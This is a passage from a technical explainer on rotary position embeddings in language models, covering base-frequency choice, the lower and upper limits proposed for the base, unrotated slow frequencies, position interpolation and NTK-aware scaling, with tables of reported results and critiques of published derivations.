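A training experiment could test where the preference comes from. Suppose a model has to find the value for a given key in a list where each value comes g tokens after its key. Wu and colleagues predict that position matters only for linking each key to its value, so the frequencies should follow 1/g however long the list is. If slow circles carry meaning, the heads that search for the matching key should use them whatever g is. Researchers would have to measure each head separately, because one head may link keys to values with fast circles while another finds the matching key with slow ones.

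## Fitting the ladder to a context length

Engineers who know how long a model's texts will be can fit the frequencies to that length before training, or before further training on longer texts. Most change only the base, but some also stop the slowest circles from turning.

### Circles that never finish a turn

Llama-2 7B has 128 coordinates per head, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens. Pair i has a wavelength of 2π · 10,000^(i/64) tokens.

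| Pair | Wavelength (tokens) | Turn over 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 full turns |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 full turns |
| 45 | 4,080 | just over one full turn |
| 46 | 4,712 | 313° |
| 54 | 14,900 | 99° |
| 63 | 54,400 | 27° |

Pairs 46 to 63, which make up 18 of the 64 pairs, never finish a turn during training, and the slowest covers only 27 degrees. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 unfinished pairs out of 64 in Llama-3 8B, which has a base of 500,000 and a training length of 8,192.

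Unfinished turns do no harm within the training length. They may help, because on a circle that stays within half a turn, tokens farther apart in the text are always farther apart on the circle. In longer texts, though, they cause trouble. At a gap of 5,000 tokens, Llama-2's slowest pair reaches 33 degrees, an angle it never reached in training, while the fast pairs repeat angles from training. Li and colleagues call the new angles out of distribution and consider them a main cause of failure on long texts.

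Choosing a base so small that every circle finishes a turn avoids new angles, but that is not enough for a model to use long texts. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* fine-tunes Llama-2 7B on 32,000-token texts with a base of 500, which gives the slowest circle a wavelength of about 2,900 tokens. Perplexity stayed low even at 128,000 tokens, but the model could no longer find information in texts of 1,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it originally trained on.

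### Raising the base

Most engineers raise the base instead. In 2023, Meta's Code Llama programming models used a base of 1,000,000, and Xiong and colleagues proposed a larger base for long texts, which they called "adjusted base frequency". According to Li and colleagues, the argument for it was that a larger base makes attention decay less with distance.

Multiplying the base by c slows pair i by a factor of c^(2i/d). If the base goes from 10,000 to 500,000, pair 0 keeps its speed, pair 32 slows by a factor of 7 and pair 63 by a factor of 47. The fastest pairs barely change, so neighbouring tokens stay easy to tell apart. But the ladder becomes sparser, with about 11 circles for each tenfold range of frequencies instead of 16.

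A larger base also leaves more pairs short of a full turn. At 4,096 tokens, raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 increases the number of these pairs from 18 to 32. Completing turns therefore can't explain any benefit a large base brings to a model trained at a fixed length. A larger base keeps more pairs close to their starting angle, where distance has little effect on the comparison of content.

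In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested when to raise the base. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to imitate Llama 4 Scout, first on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on 10 billion tokens in sequences of 128,000. A base of 10,000 throughout gave the worst results on finding facts in long texts. A base of 500,000 throughout did better, and raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 between the two stages gave the best average score.

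This fits the geometry. The model has 64 coordinates per head, so over 128,000 tokens its slowest circle makes almost three turns with a base of 10,000 but covers about 23 degrees with a base of 500,000. However, the long sequences were short documents packed together, with a mask that blocked attention between them, so training never included attention across a long gap. The model also did better when it was trained to imitate Llama 4 Scout than when it was trained on the text alone. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much a larger base helps a model trained on real long documents.

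### A lower limit on the base

To determine how large the base must be, *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* starts from the requirement that, at every distance up to L, a key resembling the query should score higher on average than an unrelated one. Much the same requirement led Zhao to reject equally spaced frequencies.

Suppose the query's coordinates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The similar key is the query plus random noise with mean zero. The unrelated key is drawn independently from the same distribution as the query. Both keys are m tokens from the query.

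Pair i of the similar key points in the same direction as pair i of the query, apart from the noise, and RoPE turns one relative to the other by mθ_i. Their dot product is |q_i|² cos(mθ_i), and the noise adds nothing on average. Each pair has two coordinates, so |q_i|² averages 2σ². The unrelated key scores zero on average. The similar key's average lead is therefore

2σ² (cos mθ_0 + cos mθ_1 + … + cos mθ_(d/2−1))

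If the coordinates have a non-zero average, it adds the same amount to both scores and the lead stays the same.

For a context length L, the lower limit on the base is the smallest value that keeps this sum from going negative at any gap m from 0 to L. The sum is also the dot product of two sinusoidal position vectors m tokens apart, so no two position vectors within the context length may be more than a right angle apart.

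No formula gives the limit, but a computer can find it by trying different bases.

| Context length | Smallest base | Base divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| 1k | 4,300 | 4 |
| 4k | 27,000 | 7 |
| 8k | 84,000 | 10 |
| 32k | 640,000 | 20 |
| 128k | 7.8 million | 60 |
| 1M | 510 million | about 500 |

The limit grows faster than the context length. A longer text has more gaps at which the cosines of the fast pairs happen to add up to a large negative number, and outweighing that sum takes more slow pairs, each of which adds about 1.

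To test the limit, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 32,000-token texts with a range of bases. Perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy at finding a number in one of many similar lines fell sharply once the base dropped below the limit. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low accuracy.

They also compared two ladders for 32,000 tokens that both avoid unfamiliar angles. The first uses a single base of 5 million. The second slows the 20 slowest pairs by a factor of eight and the rest by less. At 30,000 tokens, the model with the first ladder found the right line 27% of the time, and the model with the second never did. The sum is negative at no gaps with the first ladder and at 2,554 with the second. This is the best evidence that the sum matters even when there are no unfamiliar angles, though 27% is still a poor result.

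The limit works less well as a precise threshold. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 4,096-token texts with a base of 100, and it could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens. They count this as confirmation, but with a base of 100 the sum already goes negative at a gap of about 60 tokens, so the model reached roughly eight times further than the limit allows. They do say that the limit isn't strict, because stacked layers can pass information along in several steps.

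The derivation also assumes that every pair has the same average length, whereas trained models put most of the length on a few slow pairs. A real head's sum weights each cosine by the lengths of its pairs, and this weighted sum can stay positive at a smaller base. That may be why Llama and Llama-2 worked at their training lengths of 2,048 and 4,096 with a base of 10,000, although the derivation's minimum bases for those lengths are 16,000 and 27,000.

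*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* proposes another lower limit, which grows with the number of layers, N:

b ≥ L / arccos(ε^(1/N))

Here ε is the smallest acceptable cosine for the slowest circle after all the layers. With ε = 0.95 and 32 layers, the formula gives a minimum base of about 72,000 for 4,096 tokens, well above the 27,000 from the sum of cosines. For 32,000 tokens it gives about 579,000, below the 640,000 from the sum of cosines. The formula assumes that the cosines of successive layers multiply, but there is little reason to expect this, because every layer computes and rotates new queries and keys.

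### Is there an upper limit?

The same paper derives an upper limit on the base b from rounding. The common 32-bit number format can't distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by less than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The slowest circle turns by roughly 1/b radians per token, and if that is less than the rounding step, neighbouring positions get the same angle. To avoid this, the base would have to stay below about 8.4 million.

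This argument assumes that a program adds up the angle token by token. RoPE software normally multiplies the position by the frequency instead, and the format stores small and large products with the same relative accuracy. If the argument did apply, it and the lower limit from the sum of cosines would together leave no usable base for contexts much longer than 128,000 tokens.

In very long texts, rounding causes errors mainly on the fast circles. The fastest circle turns one radian per position, whatever the base, so its angle near position 1,000,000 is about 1,000,000 radians. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 0.06 apart, so rounding can shift the angle by almost 2 degrees.

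A result from Li and colleagues is a direct but mild counterexample to the supposed limit. They trained Llama-3 8B further on 64,000-token texts with a base of 10 million, slightly above that limit, and with ordinary RoPE the model scored 97.6% on recall at that length.

### What a large base costs

Apart from rounding, a large base can make a model worse on texts longer than those it was trained on. Oka and colleagues trained small models on 512-token texts, then measured perplexity at several lengths without further training.

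| Base | 512 tokens | 1,512 tokens | 2,512 tokens | 3,512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 19.58 | 21.19 | 24.20 | 27.42 |
| 10,000 | 19.39 | 43.63 | 84.45 | over 100 |
| 500,000 | 19.35 | 40.39 | 77.90 | over 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.35 | 37.94 | 74.26 | over 100 |

Researchers report that a large base is slightly better within the training length but much worse beyond it. They advise setting the base close to the training length if the model has to handle longer texts, and higher if it doesn't.

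The table supports only part of this. A base of 512 is clearly the best beyond the training length, but among the other three bases, the largest does best there rather than worst. Perplexity also failed to reflect the loss of retrieval in Llama-2 with a base of 500. A base of 512 is far too small by the sum-of-cosines rule, so these models may predict long texts well mainly by ignoring their distant parts.

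Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, found another case in which a base of 10,000 does badly. They trained five-layer transformers to decide whether a string of letters follows a rule. The training strings had at most 40 letters, and the test strings had 41 to 500. They recorded the longest length up to which each model made no mistakes, then averaged over 15 runs.

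| Rule | No position code | Base 10,000 | Range for the six other bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with *a* | 50.8 | 45.5 | 54.8 to 99.8 |
| Starts with *a* | 470.5 | 146.9 | 166.7 to 402.9 |
| Contains *ab* | 92.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 to 61.9 |
| Consists of *ab* repeated | not reported as an average | 66.0 | 48.1 to 65.1 |

On the first two rules, 10,000 did worse than the six other bases, which included both smaller and larger values, but on the last rule it did best. Jerad and colleagues conclude that the right base depends on the task, and they cite an earlier study in which 10,000 was also the worst choice for fine-tuned language models.

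But the experiment tested only bases of 10⁻¹², 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 1, 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹², so every base smaller than 10,000 was 1 or less. With a base of 1, all circles have the same frequency. Below 1, the frequencies rise along the ladder instead of falling. Because whole turns don't change a circle's position, circles that advance by thousands of radians per token effectively have an irregular mixture of speeds. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a moderately smaller base, between 1 and 10,000, would help.

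The large bases are easier to interpret. The models have 64 coordinates split over eight heads, which leaves four circles per head. With a base of 10¹², the frequencies are 1, 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Over 500 letters, the circle with frequency 10⁻³ turns by 29 degrees and the two slower ones hardly move, so the model has almost no position code on most of its coordinates. It did best among the rotary models on "starts with *a*", which is also the rule on which having no position code worked best.

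### Leaving the slowest circles unrotated

If slow pairs are useful because they barely rotate, an engineer can stop them from rotating at all. The p-RoPE method does this by keeping the ordinary frequencies for the fastest fraction p of the pairs and setting the other pairs' frequencies to zero. Pythia also rotates only some of the coordinates, but it fits the whole range of frequencies into those coordinates.

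An unrotated pair always adds 1 to the sum used to derive the lower limit on the base. If at least half of the pairs don't rotate, the sum can't be negative at any gap, whatever the base.

The comparison of full and partial rotation in 2-billion-parameter Gemma models also included p-RoPE. These are the perplexities for texts of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Setting | Wiki | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
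| All pairs rotated, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All pairs rotated, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the pairs lowered perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia articles and by about 0.01% on instructions. These gains are so small that the main result is that stopping those pairs did no harm. Stopping three quarters of the pairs made the models worse, so they need some of the middle speeds. These experiments didn't test longer texts, where the method should matter most.

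Li and colleagues object to the sharp boundary between rotating and unrotated pairs. In a ladder that continues to very low frequencies, each wave in the score has slightly slower neighbours, and at large gaps they largely cancel. If the ladder stops abruptly at a frequency θ_c, the waves next to the boundary have no slower neighbours to cancel them. This leaves a ripple with a wavelength of 2π/θ_c, whose height shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. The ripple could raise or lower the scores of tokens at certain distances regardless of their content. Engineers call the same effect ringing when it occurs in, for example, sound filters that cut off a band of frequencies too sharply.

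Their method, CoPE, slows the last pairs gradually. For pairs below a chosen frequency θ_start, it multiplies each frequency by

w = ½ [1 + cos(π (θ_start − θ_i) / (θ_start − θ_min))]

where θ_min is the lowest frequency in the ladder. The multiplier falls smoothly from 1 at θ_start to 0 at θ_min. Li and colleagues start at pair 44 of 64, with a base of 10 million. Pair 45 keeps 88% of its speed, pair 48 keeps 29% and pair 54 only 1%, so about half of the 20 affected pairs hardly rotate.

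One experiment extended Llama-3 8B's context length from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens in three ways, using ordinary RoPE, a hard cut-off or CoPE, then averaged each method's scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks. For the two longest lengths, it also applied YaRN, a rule for stretching the frequencies.

| Context length | RoPE | Hard cut-off | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 55.7 | 54.8 | 58.1 |
| 64k | 52.9 | 50.7 | 58.7 |
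| 128k | 44.3 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| 256k | 14.4 | 18.2 | 28.5 |

CoPE has the highest average at every length. Clipping 20 pairs worked better than clipping 29 or 34. The hard cut-off is worse than ordinary RoPE up to 64,000 tokens and better beyond that. The order varies by task. At 128,000 tokens, for example, the hard cut-off beats CoPE on recall (82.1 to 76.0) and on question answering with retrieved passages (62.1 to 56.8).

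Ripples probably don't explain the hard cut-off's losses at the shorter lengths. With a base of 10 million, pair 44 has a wavelength of about 408,000 tokens, so the ripple would go through less than a sixth of its cycle within 64,000 tokens.

Most of CoPE's advantage at 64,000 tokens comes from summaries, where the score rises from 11.1 to 30.9, and from questions about long documents, where it rises from 7.7 to 15.1. Strangely, the score for document questions also doubles at 8,000 tokens, from 6.5 to 13.1, although at that length the method changes no angle by more than about 7 degrees. Differences between training runs may explain part of the gain, and repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much.

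### Bases in released models

The table compares the bases of several models with the lower limit from the sum of cosines. The first four rows come from *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, the Qwen3 row from Oka and colleagues, and the Llama 4 Scout row from Huber and colleagues. Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout appeared in 2025, and the last two rows show research models from 2026.

| Model | Base | What rotates | Context length | Lower limit |
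|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 10,000 | all pairs | 2k | 16,000 |
| Llama-2 7B | 10,000 | all pairs | 4k | 27,000 |
| Llama-3 8B | 500,000 | all pairs | 8k | 84,000 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1,000,000 | all pairs | 32k | 640,000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,000,000 | all pairs | 40k | 640,000 to 2.1 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | 500,000 | some layers only | 10M | over 510 million |
| Huber and colleagues' 1.1B model | 10,000, then 500,000 | all layers | 128k | 7.8 million |
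| Li and colleagues' Llama-3 8B | 10,000,000 | 44 of 64 pairs at full speed | 64k | 2.1 million |

Llama-3 and Mistral have bases above the limit, and the earlier Llama models have bases below it. The base of Huber and colleagues' model is one-sixteenth of the limit for its context length. Its heads are smaller than those of the other models, which would change the exact limit, but hardly by enough to close that gap.

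Llama 4 Scout is the most extreme case. Its base is about a thousandth of the limit for even a tenth of its context length, and the slowest circle in its rotary layers makes about four turns over 10 million tokens. The limit applies only to the rotary layers, and the model can use its layers without a position code for the longest gaps between tokens. Mixing the two kinds of layer applies the idea of p-RoPE to whole layers instead of pairs of coordinates.

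## Stretching every circle equally: position interpolation

An engineer can't choose a new ladder for a model that is already trained, and simply giving the model longer texts doesn't work. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B, trained on 2,048-token sequences, on books from the PG-19 collection. Its perplexity was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, about as high as an untrained model's. RoPE models still fail this way. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) describes one trained on 512-token texts, whose perplexity rose from 23.5 to 905 when tested at lengths up to 65,536 tokens.

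### Why scores go wrong beyond the training length

*Jet-Long* (2026) attributes such failures both to the unfamiliar angles that slow circles reach at long gaps and to softmax spreading its weight over more tokens, which leaves less for the relevant ones.

The extra tokens can't be the main cause in LLaMA's case. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) halved every frequency in LLaMA 7B and, with no further training, ran it on 4,096-token maths papers. Its perplexity was 3.90, slightly better than the original model's 4.05 at 2,048 tokens. Attention still had 4,096 tokens to spread over, so the angles must cause most of the loss in performance.

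Chen and colleagues explain how unfamiliar angles could do it. The attention score is a sum of waves, and large waves can cancel inside the training length without cancelling outside it. Suppose a query and key give LLaMA's two slowest circles coefficients of 100 and −100. Together these circles contribute

100 cos(rθ_63) − 100 cos(rθ_62)

to the score at a gap of r tokens. Both cosines stay close to 1 during training, so the total never exceeds 0.92 up to a gap of 2,048. It reaches 3.6 at 4,096 and about 22 at 20,000. With more slow circles, the waves can cancel more closely inside the training length and grow apart faster beyond it.

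To show how large the effect can get, Chen and colleagues drew 2,048 random values, one for each gap, and fitted them with a sum of waves at LLaMA's 64 frequencies. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the training length, then rose above 8,000 beyond it. Almost every set of random values gave a curve like this.

The fit shows that RoPE allows such scores, but not that LLaMA computes them. A score of 8,000 needs coefficients whose sizes add up to at least 8,000, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure the coefficients in a trained model. When they penalised large coefficients in the fit, the values outside the training length could stay comparable to those inside. Their code also solves nearly redundant equations in 32-bit arithmetic, so the 8,000 probably depends partly on rounding errors. But a model can fail with much smaller scores, since softmax gives a score 22,000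 times the weight of one that is 10 lower.

*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) applies the same reasoning to added sinusoidal codes, where positions beyond the training length also give the model inputs unlike any it saw in training.

### Dividing every position by the same number

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is position interpolation. To extend a model from L tokens to sL, they replace position m with m/s. The angle of circle i becomes

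(m/s)θ_i = m(θ_i/s)

so this is the same as dividing every frequency by s. For an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, s is 4. The token at position 8,000 moves to position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a position apart. Fractional positions are no problem, because a circle has a point for every real number. (One equation in the YaRN paper gives the new position as s·m, which would move the token to 32,000. The paper's appendix has the correct form.)

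A programmer known as kaiokendev found the same method independently, and Chen and colleagues learned of it just before they released their paper. *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context*, kaiokendev's description of an extended model, lists several other attempts, including random and shifted positions. Only "dilated RoPE" worked consistently. The fine-tuning used 1,200 samples, about 400 of them longer than 2,048 tokens.

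The table shows what an extension to 8,192 tokens does to LLaMA's fastest and slowest circles.

| | Fastest circle | Slowest circle |
|---|---|---|
| Turn over 2,048 tokens in training | 326 full turns | 13.6° |
| Turn over 8,192 tokens, original frequencies | 1,304 full turns | 54.2° |
| Turn over 8,192 tokens, stretched | 326 full turns | 13.6° |
| Turn between neighbouring tokens, original | 57.3° | 0.007° |
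| Turn between neighbouring tokens, stretched | 14.3° | 0.002° |

Stretching keeps the slowest circle within the angles it covered in training. It doesn't help the fastest circle, which had already covered every angle hundreds of times. Neighbouring positions on the fastest circle also become much harder to tell apart, because their squared distance on a circle of radius 1 falls from 0.92 to 0.06. Stretching multiplies every circle's field by s and divides its resolution by s.

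Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, call this kind of loss positional insensitivity, in which moving a token by one place changes its score too little for attention to distinguish the two positions. It can hurt tasks that require a model to find the item just before or after a target.

Stretching also redirects heads that already work. A gap of r tokens now gets the score that a gap of r/s had before, so with s = 4, a head that used to prefer the previous token prefers the one four places back. Slow circles also turn less at familiar gaps. At a gap of 2,000 tokens, the slowest one turns 3.3 degrees instead of 13.2. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that every rule that keeps slow circles within their trained angles also changes their angles at familiar gaps, and that this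 disturbs the heads that compare content, especially over long distances. These changes are one reason to fine-tune a model after stretching it.

### The bound and the factor of 600

A stretched model needs scores at gaps such as 7.25, which never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues set out to prove that these scores lie close to the ones the model already knows. If r lies between the whole numbers r_1 and r_2 = r_1 + 1, and line(r) is the straight line joining the scores at those two gaps, their theorem is

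|score(r) − line(r)| ≤ d · max|h_i| · (r − r_1)(r_2 − r) / (8 ln b)

Here |h_i| is the size of wave i. The product (r − r_1)(r_2 − r) is largest halfway between the two gaps, where it is 1/4. With a base of 10,000, the denominator becomes 4 × 8 × ln 10,000 = 294.73, and the limit is

d · max|h_i| / 294.73

or 0.43 max|h_i| for LLaMA's 128 coordinates per head.

The proof uses the fact that, over an interval of length 1, a curve differs from its chord by at most an eighth of its largest second derivative. For a wave of size |h_i| and frequency θ_i, that derivative is at most |h_i|θ_i², so the bound depends on the sum of the θ_i². Chen and colleagues replace this sum with d/(4 ln b), which is 3.47, but the sum is 4.00. They reversed an inequality, since e^x is always at least 1 + x.

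The correct constant is about 256, which makes the limit max|h_i|/2. The printed limit can fail, but only slightly. If all the waves have the same size |h| and peak halfway between two whole-number gaps, the score there is 0.49|h| above the line.

For gaps beyond the training length, Chen and colleagues use the upper bound from Su and colleagues' decay argument, which is at least 2d · max|h_i|. Dividing this by d · max|h_i|/294.73 gives a ratio of 589, which they round to 600. With the corrected constant, the ratio is 512. Also replacing the upper bound with the tighter limit of (d/2) · max|h_i|, which holds at every gap, lowers the ratio to 128.

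Such a ratio doesn't prove that the method works, because a high upper bound doesn't make a score high. Scores within the training length have the same loose bound and cause no trouble. Also, one bound limits the score's departure from a line, while the other limits the whole score.

A more practical objection is that the interpolation bound doesn't contain s, so it is the same for a model stretched by 2 and one stretched by 16. A score can also lie very close to the line and still be the score for the wrong gap. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA 7B gets much worse as s grows. Peng and colleagues measured its perplexity at 2,048 tokens on maths papers as 4.05 before stretching, 4.36 with s = 2, 7.09 with s = 4, over 10 with s = 8 and over 100 with s = 16. They call the bound insufficient for predicting how a model responds.

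### Experiments with LLaMA

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Chen and colleagues stretched LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters and fine-tuned them for 1,000 steps on the Pile, a large text collection. For comparison, they fine-tuned unstretched models on 8,192-token texts for 10,000 steps. These are the perplexities of the 7-billion-parameter models on PG-19.

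| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned for 8,192, not stretched | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 | – | – |
| Stretched to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 | – | – |
| Stretched to 16,384 | 7.11 | 6.93 | 6.82 | 6.83 | – |
| Stretched to 32,768 | 7.23 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 6.80 | 6.77 |

Given more text, the stretched models generally predicted the next token better, but the unstretched model did worse, despite training for ten times as many steps. Most of the adaptation happened quickly. The model stretched to 16,384 tokens went from a perplexity of 112 at that length to 7.05 after 200 steps.

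Chen and colleagues also hid a five-digit number in a long filler text and asked the models to repeat it. After 200 steps, the stretched models could find the number anywhere in their extended context. The unstretched model's range grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens in 10,000 steps. A distance counted as within range if the model succeeded in at least two of ten attempts, so the test shows that a model can retrieve information from that distance but doesn't show that it can do so reliably.

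Stretched models did worse on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.1, the version stretched to 8,192 tokens scored 73.2, and the version stretched to 32,768 scored 64.7. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ may require close attention to word order, which fits the loss of resolution. But the 8,192-token version scored 75.5 when fine-tuned on RedPajama, another text collection, so the choice of training text accounts for some of the drop.

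Results on long texts were also mixed at the longest extension, a factor of 16. On maths papers, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity fell to 2.24 at 16,384 tokens but rose to 2.48 at 32,768. Peng and colleagues put the practical limit of equal stretching at a factor of about eight, even with fine-tuning, and proposed stretching the fast circles less than the slow ones.

### When equal stretching should help

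Wu and colleagues, who derived the π/W rule, offer an explanation based on the text itself. They describe a task by its dependency width W and by P_W, the distribution of the distances that matter for a prediction. The task is self-similar if lengthening the text by a factor of s multiplies all these distances by s, so that P_(sW) is P_W stretched by s.

Let U(θ, W) be the average contrast, 1 − cos(rθ), over the distances r in P_W. For a self-similar task, Wu and colleagues prove that

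U(θ/s, sW) = U(θ, W)

The proof is that each distance r becomes sr and each frequency θ becomes θ/s, so their product is still rθ. The best frequency also changes from π/W to π/(sW), which is the same change position interpolation makes.

The theorem amounts to a change of units, and natural language doesn't strictly meet its condition. An adjective usually stands next to its noun, and making the document four times longer doesn't put three words between them. A longer text adds distant dependencies but keeps the short ones. So language can at best be self-similar over longer distances, but stretching every circle equally changes the short distances too.

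### A middle pair or a fixed offset

A test by Wu and colleagues distinguishes tasks where the distance to the relevant item grows with the length of the input from tasks where it stays fixed. They trained a small two-layer attention network on eight item–label pairs followed by a query item. The correct label was always the one in the fifth pair. The network could therefore learn to look either at the middle of the list or a fixed distance back, since both rules fit the training data equally well.

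With 16 pairs, we can tell whether the network attends to a fixed distance or to the middle of the list. In the training list, the middle item is the fifth, eight tokens before the query. In the longer list, the middle item is the ninth, 16 tokens before the query, and the item eight tokens back is the 13th. Without stretching, the network attended to the same distance as before. Halving every frequency moved its attention towards the middle.

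Stretching therefore helps if the right answer is the middle pair and hurts if it is the pair at a fixed distance. The formula predicts this because halving the frequencies doubles the gap at which any given score occurs. Even for the middle pair the match isn't exact, since the fifth label was seven tokens before the query in training, which doubles to 14, but the ninth label is 15 tokens back.

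### Is language self-similar?

To test natural language, Wu and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about another. They split the same documents into tokens with several vocabularies. A larger vocabulary produces longer tokens, so 100 tokens cover more text. The curves of mutual information against token distance looked much the same for all vocabularies, which suggests that language has no characteristic scale, at least over the modest range of scales that changing the vocabulary can cover.

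Earlier measurements suggest the same. According to *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016), mutual information in English and French text falls roughly as a power law with distance, so each doubling of the distance reduces it by about the same factor. But much of the long-range information in those samples seems to have come from poems and HTML-like markup. *L²M* (2025) adds that mutual information between two tokens misses dependencies that involve many tokens at once, which may matter most in a long document.

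Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024), in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, used a large language model to measure how surprising each token was. Surprise fluctuated similarly at scales from clauses to long passages. The median Hurst parameter, which is 0.5 for a series with no long-range dependence and higher if distant parts are related, was about 0.70. They used only about the first 2,000 tokens of each document, so their results don't cover the longer contexts to which engineers extend models.

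Documents of separate maths questions had a Hurst parameter of 0.50, compared with 0.65 to 0.79 for the seven other kinds of text, including web pages, code and legal texts. Adding questions to such a document makes it longer without lengthening any dependency.

### The failure on arithmetic

Wu and colleagues tested equal stretching on text of this kind. They joined random problems, each with two numbers of one to five digits, into sequences of up to 16,384 tokens and gave them to Llama-2 7B, whose training length is 4,096. An answer counted as correct only if the model predicted all its tokens. The original model did well up to 4,096 tokens and failed beyond that. The stretched versions got some answers right in longer sequences, but their accuracy dropped at every position, even within the training length.

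Perplexity shows the same loss.

| Version | First 2,048 tokens | 2,048–4,096 | 4,096–8,192 | 8,192–16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.09 | 2.05 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Stretched by 2 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | – |
| Stretched by 4 | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

Stretching by 4 improves perplexity beyond 8,192 tokens from over 100 to 15.38. But perplexity on the answers alone was about 16 in the 16,384-token test, which is worse than the 10 that guessing digits at random would give.

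Stretching raises perplexity far more on arithmetic than on ordinary text, even when neither test uses fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues contrast these numbers with the PG-19 results, where stretching barely affected perplexity, but that comparison isn't fair because Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned their models for 1,000 steps and the arithmetic test used no fine-tuning. For a closer match, Peng and colleagues stretched Llama-2 7B by 2 without fine-tuning, and its perplexity on the first 2,048 tokens of maths papers rose from 4.00 to 4.30. With the same stretching, the same model's perplexity on arithmetic rose from 2.09 to 5.26.

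The cause is less certain. Arithmetic isn't self-similar, but it also depends on the exact order of digits, so coarser resolution would harm it at any length. A task with short, fixed dependencies that tolerates small errors in position would help separate the two explanations. If stretching hurt that task as well, the mismatch in scale would be the more likely cause.

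## Stretching circles unequally: NTK-aware scaling, YaRN and later rules

Equal stretching slows the fast circles as much as the slow ones, even though only the slow ones reach unfamiliar angles in longer texts. Several later rules slow the slowest circles by the full factor s and the fast ones little or not at all. We can compare these rules using a head like those in Llama-2 7B, with 128 coordinates, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens. Extending it to 65,536 tokens gives s = 16.

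### How much equal stretching blurs

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *LongRoPE* that equal stretching leaves positions "crowded". In the example, if all 64 circles have radius 1, stretching them equally reduces the squared distance between neighbouring positions from 3.81 to 0.016.

Peng and colleagues support this criticism by citing Tancik and colleagues, who use the neural tangent kernel to argue that networks learn fine detail slowly from slow waves. RoPE also turns a single number, the position, into points on circles, so slowing every circle should make small differences in position harder to learn.

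This is a reason to spare the fast circles, but it doesn't determine how much to slow each one. The argument also comes from networks that take the circles as inputs, whereas RoPE uses them to rotate queries and keys. Because the theory describes how quickly a network learns, it can't explain why unequal stretching helps a model that gets no further training. A simpler explanation is that a head trained to find the previous token keeps working if the fast circles still turn by the angles it learned.

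### A larger base

A programmer known as bloc97 posted the first unequal rule on Reddit in 2023 and called it NTK-aware scaling. It replaces the base b with a larger base b′, chosen so that the fastest circle keeps its speed and the slowest slows by a factor of exactly s.

Any base meets the first condition, because pair 0 always has a frequency of 1. The slowest pair is number d/2 − 1, and its frequency is b^(−(d−2)/d). The second condition is therefore

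b′^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d)

Raising both sides to the power d/(d − 2) gives

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

In the example, b′ is 10,000 × 16^(128/126), or about 167,200. Pair i slows by a factor of 16^(i/63), so each circle's slowdown factor is 4.5% larger than that of the circle before it.

Only the slowest circle slows by the full factor of 16, which causes problems near the new limit. Pair 46, the fastest of the unfinished circles, makes 0.87 turns over 4,096 tokens. NTK-aware scaling slows it by a factor of only 7.6, so it makes 1.84 turns over 65,536 tokens. At a gap of about 31,000 tokens, it passes the last angle it reached in training. Soon afterwards it begins a second turn, where distant tokens get the same angles as much closer ones. Some slower circles go beyond their trained angles and are still at new ones when they reach the limit. Pair 55, for example, covered 86 degrees in training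 and covers 122 at the new length.

Tests of LLaMA 7B, whose training length is 2,048 tokens, fit this explanation. A circle first leaves the trained range at about 3,200 tokens with s = 2, 5,000 with s = 4 and 7,900 with s = 8. Peng and colleagues measured these perplexities without fine-tuning the model, using ten long documents from Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical texts.

| Scale factor | At half the new length | At the full new length |
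|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.08 | 5.97 |
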